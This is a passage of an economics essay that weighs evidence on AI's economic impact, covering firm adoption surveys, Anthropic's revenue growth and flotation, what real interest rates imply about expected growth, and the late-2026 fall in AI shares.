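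Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In his slides, Narayanan converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that an hour with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but a computer cost far more than a free chatbot. oliviahelens considers the computer a poor comparison and prefers social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to take off. She also points out that surveys of adults leave out AI that companies build into their own systems.

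Surveys of firms show steady growth in use:

- The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and later widened the question to any business function. Answers to the two versions can't form one series. On the same question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).
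- McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

If the Census figure keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years. That would be much faster than electrification, but a firm counts as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or writes one newsletter. McKinsey's flat 37% has a similar weakness, because a firm whose profit rose 1% last year and 10% this year answers yes both times. The gains could therefore grow while the share stays the same.

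Programming should show the effects of AI early, because programmers adopted it first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law can explain why releases rose less than coding activity. If writing code was about 36% of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would produce 1.3 times as many releases. Downloads may not have kept up because the additional programs weren't very good, or because users had no time for more software, in which case better AI wouldn't have helped.

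METR's trials can't show how much current AI tools affect programmers' productivity, because the early trial tested tools that are now obsolete and too many programmers refused to work without AI in the later one.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and that finding is just as important. A gap confined to new entrants could mean that AI does the simple work juniors used to do. It could also mean that employers stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, which would be weak evidence of what it can do. Either way, the overall effect is still too small to contradict Noah Smith's view that most people live and work as before.

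### Thirteen times the revenue

Money is the one economic series that has grown as fast as the capability charts. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, compared with $2.55 billion a year earlier, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), a report on the company's prospectus. The quarterly figures come from that report, from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and, by subtraction, from the totals in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026):

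| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of previous quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 | $0.7 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 | $2.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 | $6.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 | $5.4 billion |

Growth slowed sharply in the last quarter, in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Still, growing 1.5-fold every quarter would mean growing about fivefold a year. One quarter isn't enough to tell whether demand weakened, competitors caught up or Anthropic ran short of chips.

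The increase came largely from existing customers using AI more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If that holds across its business, these customers account for roughly 70% of a thirteenfold increase in revenue. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Nearly all of this would be missed in a survey that records only whether firms use AI.

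Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast partly because it sells over an internet that other companies built, to customers who already own computers. This complicates comparisons with earlier technologies, since an electricity company had to run wires to a building before it could sell anything there, and a computer maker had to ship a machine. Anthropic is also only one company, and can grow by taking customers from OpenAI. Nvidia's revenue from data centres, a broader measure of the industry, also grew very fast, rising 110% in a year to $107.6 billion a quarter, according to Kiplinger (2026). But it measures what AI companies and their suppliers spend, and some of that spending is a bet on customers who have yet to appear.

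AI revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of total pay in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which Kiplinger puts at about $35 trillion a year. Kiplinger also cites an estimate by The Economist that AI must bring in about $3 trillion a year by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn a normal return. That is 44 times Anthropic's current rate.

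Revenue is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because firms pay for AI before they know how it will affect their profits, and McKinsey's survey suggests that many still don't know. But customers probably wouldn't spend nine times as much on a product that had failed them, so the revenue is good evidence that AI can do work these customers value.

### What interest rates imply about growth

Hanania bases much of his case on market indicators. The pseudonymous critic Mouthy Infidel replied that METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends suggests transformation very soon. Investors have a stronger incentive to be right than people who extrapolate trends, because they lose money when they are wrong.

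The market price with the most direct link to economic growth is the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow, which pushes the rate up. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the interest rate should be 3% when people expect 2% growth and 11% when they expect 10%.

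Suppose investors were certain that growth would stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 10%. A 30-year bond should then pay 3% for the first ten years and 11% for the other 20, an average of about 8.3% a year. The US government's inflation-protected bonds have never paid close to that, so investors as a group clearly aren't certain that such a jump is coming.

They could still consider it a real possibility. A dollar from the bond is worth most to its owner in the future where the jump never happens and everyone is poorer, so that future has the greater influence on the price. With the same assumptions, the 30-year rate depends on the chance of a jump like this:

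| Chance that growth jumps to 10% | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A one-in-ten chance that the economy changes beyond recognition thus adds only about 0.3 percentage points to real interest rates. Nobody could distinguish so small a rise from the effects of government deficits, central bank policy and the enormous loans that pay for data centres. Low real rates are good evidence that investors don't generally expect explosive growth, but very weak evidence against a modest chance of it.

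The rule also assumes that bond investors have thought about AI and expect to share in the gains. A pension fund that buys bonds to meet its obligations may have done neither. Interest rates also move from week to week for reasons unrelated to AI. Martin notes in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, a Financial Times commentary, that US government bonds rose in price in early November while AI shares fell. Higher bond prices mean lower yields, but investors who bought bonds for safety may not have changed their expectations for growth in the 2040s.

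### The fall in AI shares

American technology shares peaked on 6 October 2026. By 2 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen more than 10% (Bloomberg, *Nasdaq 100 Enters Correction as Megacap Results Amplify AI Fears*, 2026). The broader Nasdaq index fell 5% on 5 November and another 5.3% on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026).

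Disappointing news about AI's abilities can hardly have triggered the sell-off. Investors sold heavily on 5 November, when METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic, and again on 20 November, when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The timing on two days doesn't prove what investors' motives were.

Share prices depend on expected profits. In the simplest formula, a company is worth

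value = next year's payout / (required return − expected growth)

If a company is due to pay its owners $10 billion next year, and investors require a 10% return and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year, the company is worth $200 billion. If they lower that growth forecast to 3%, it is worth $143 billion, 29% less. Cheaper competitors or more expensive chips would be enough to cause that fall, even if the company's models kept getting better.

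Most analysts gave explanations of this kind. Bloomberg describes growing doubts about when the hundreds of billions spent on AI will pay off, and Alphabet had its worst day ever after its advertising and search revenue fell short of forecasts. In the November elections, voters in several states backed measures to delay or restrict data centres, which makes them slower and more expensive to build. Nvidia's chief executive resigned and was later reinstated. Martin also points to debt and circular financing. According to figures she cites from the Bank for International Settlements, more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms. She writes that AI clearly works, but that the internet also worked and still crashed the markets.

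Debt helps explain which shares fell furthest. A data-centre company might own $100 billion of equipment and owe $70 billion, which leaves its shares worth $30 billion. If the equipment loses a fifth of its value, the shares lose two thirds of theirs. The economics newsletter econjared shows that chipmakers, hard-drive makers and companies that borrow to build and rent out data centres rose most before the fall and then fell most. CoreWeave, one of those borrowers, lost 70% between May and 5 November. Established companies that don't depend on AI for most of their income held up better. If investors had sold because they had decided that AI doesn't work, they would have had less reason to single out the companies with the most debt.

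Anthropic's flotation raised $91 billion in the middle of the slump and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or some 42 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. Investors expected its business to become much larger. But a very profitable ordinary technology could justify the same price, so the valuation doesn't support the idea of a qualitative shift either.

Kiplinger writes that "society's gains and shareholders' returns are not the same thing." Railways and the internet are precedents for this. The Nasdaq lost nearly 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the internet went on to change commerce and communication.

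A crash could still slow AI progress by cutting off funding. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, or 25 times its revenue over the past year, almost all for computing. The company has acknowledged that it may need to borrow. If lenders pull back and developers can't afford larger training runs, progress could slow in 2027 for reasons unrelated to the technology's limits. Anyone who looked only at the benchmarks might then wrongly conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

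### Telling slow spread from weak ability

Total productivity, the share of firms using AI and AI stock prices would look much the same whether AI was capable but slow to spread or unable to do most of the work. Data on the people and firms that use AI most are better for telling these two cases apart. If AI is capable, heavy users should benefit a lot and keep increasing their use even while others lag behind, but if it isn't, they should cut back once the novelty wears off.

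Anthropic's ninefold increase in spending by existing customers supports the first explanation but isn't conclusive, because managers can pay for a disappointing product for a year or two in the hope that it will improve or for fear of falling behind. Spending by the same customers in 2027 and 2028 will be a stronger test, especially if money is tight. McKinsey's survey would be more useful if it tracked the profits of firms that have already scaled up agents, instead of counting how many firms report any effect.

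When factories switched to electricity, owners of old ones had shafts, belts and buildings to replace, whereas someone building a new one could design it around small motors from the start. If old habits and structures similarly limit the gains from AI, companies founded since 2023 should be pulling ahead of older rivals in the same business. This comparison would work best in a lightly regulated industry such as software, because a new hospital has to obey the same rules as an old one. If even new software companies with skilled staff and no old systems gained little from AI, slow adaptation would be a poor explanation, and the models themselves would probably be the limit.
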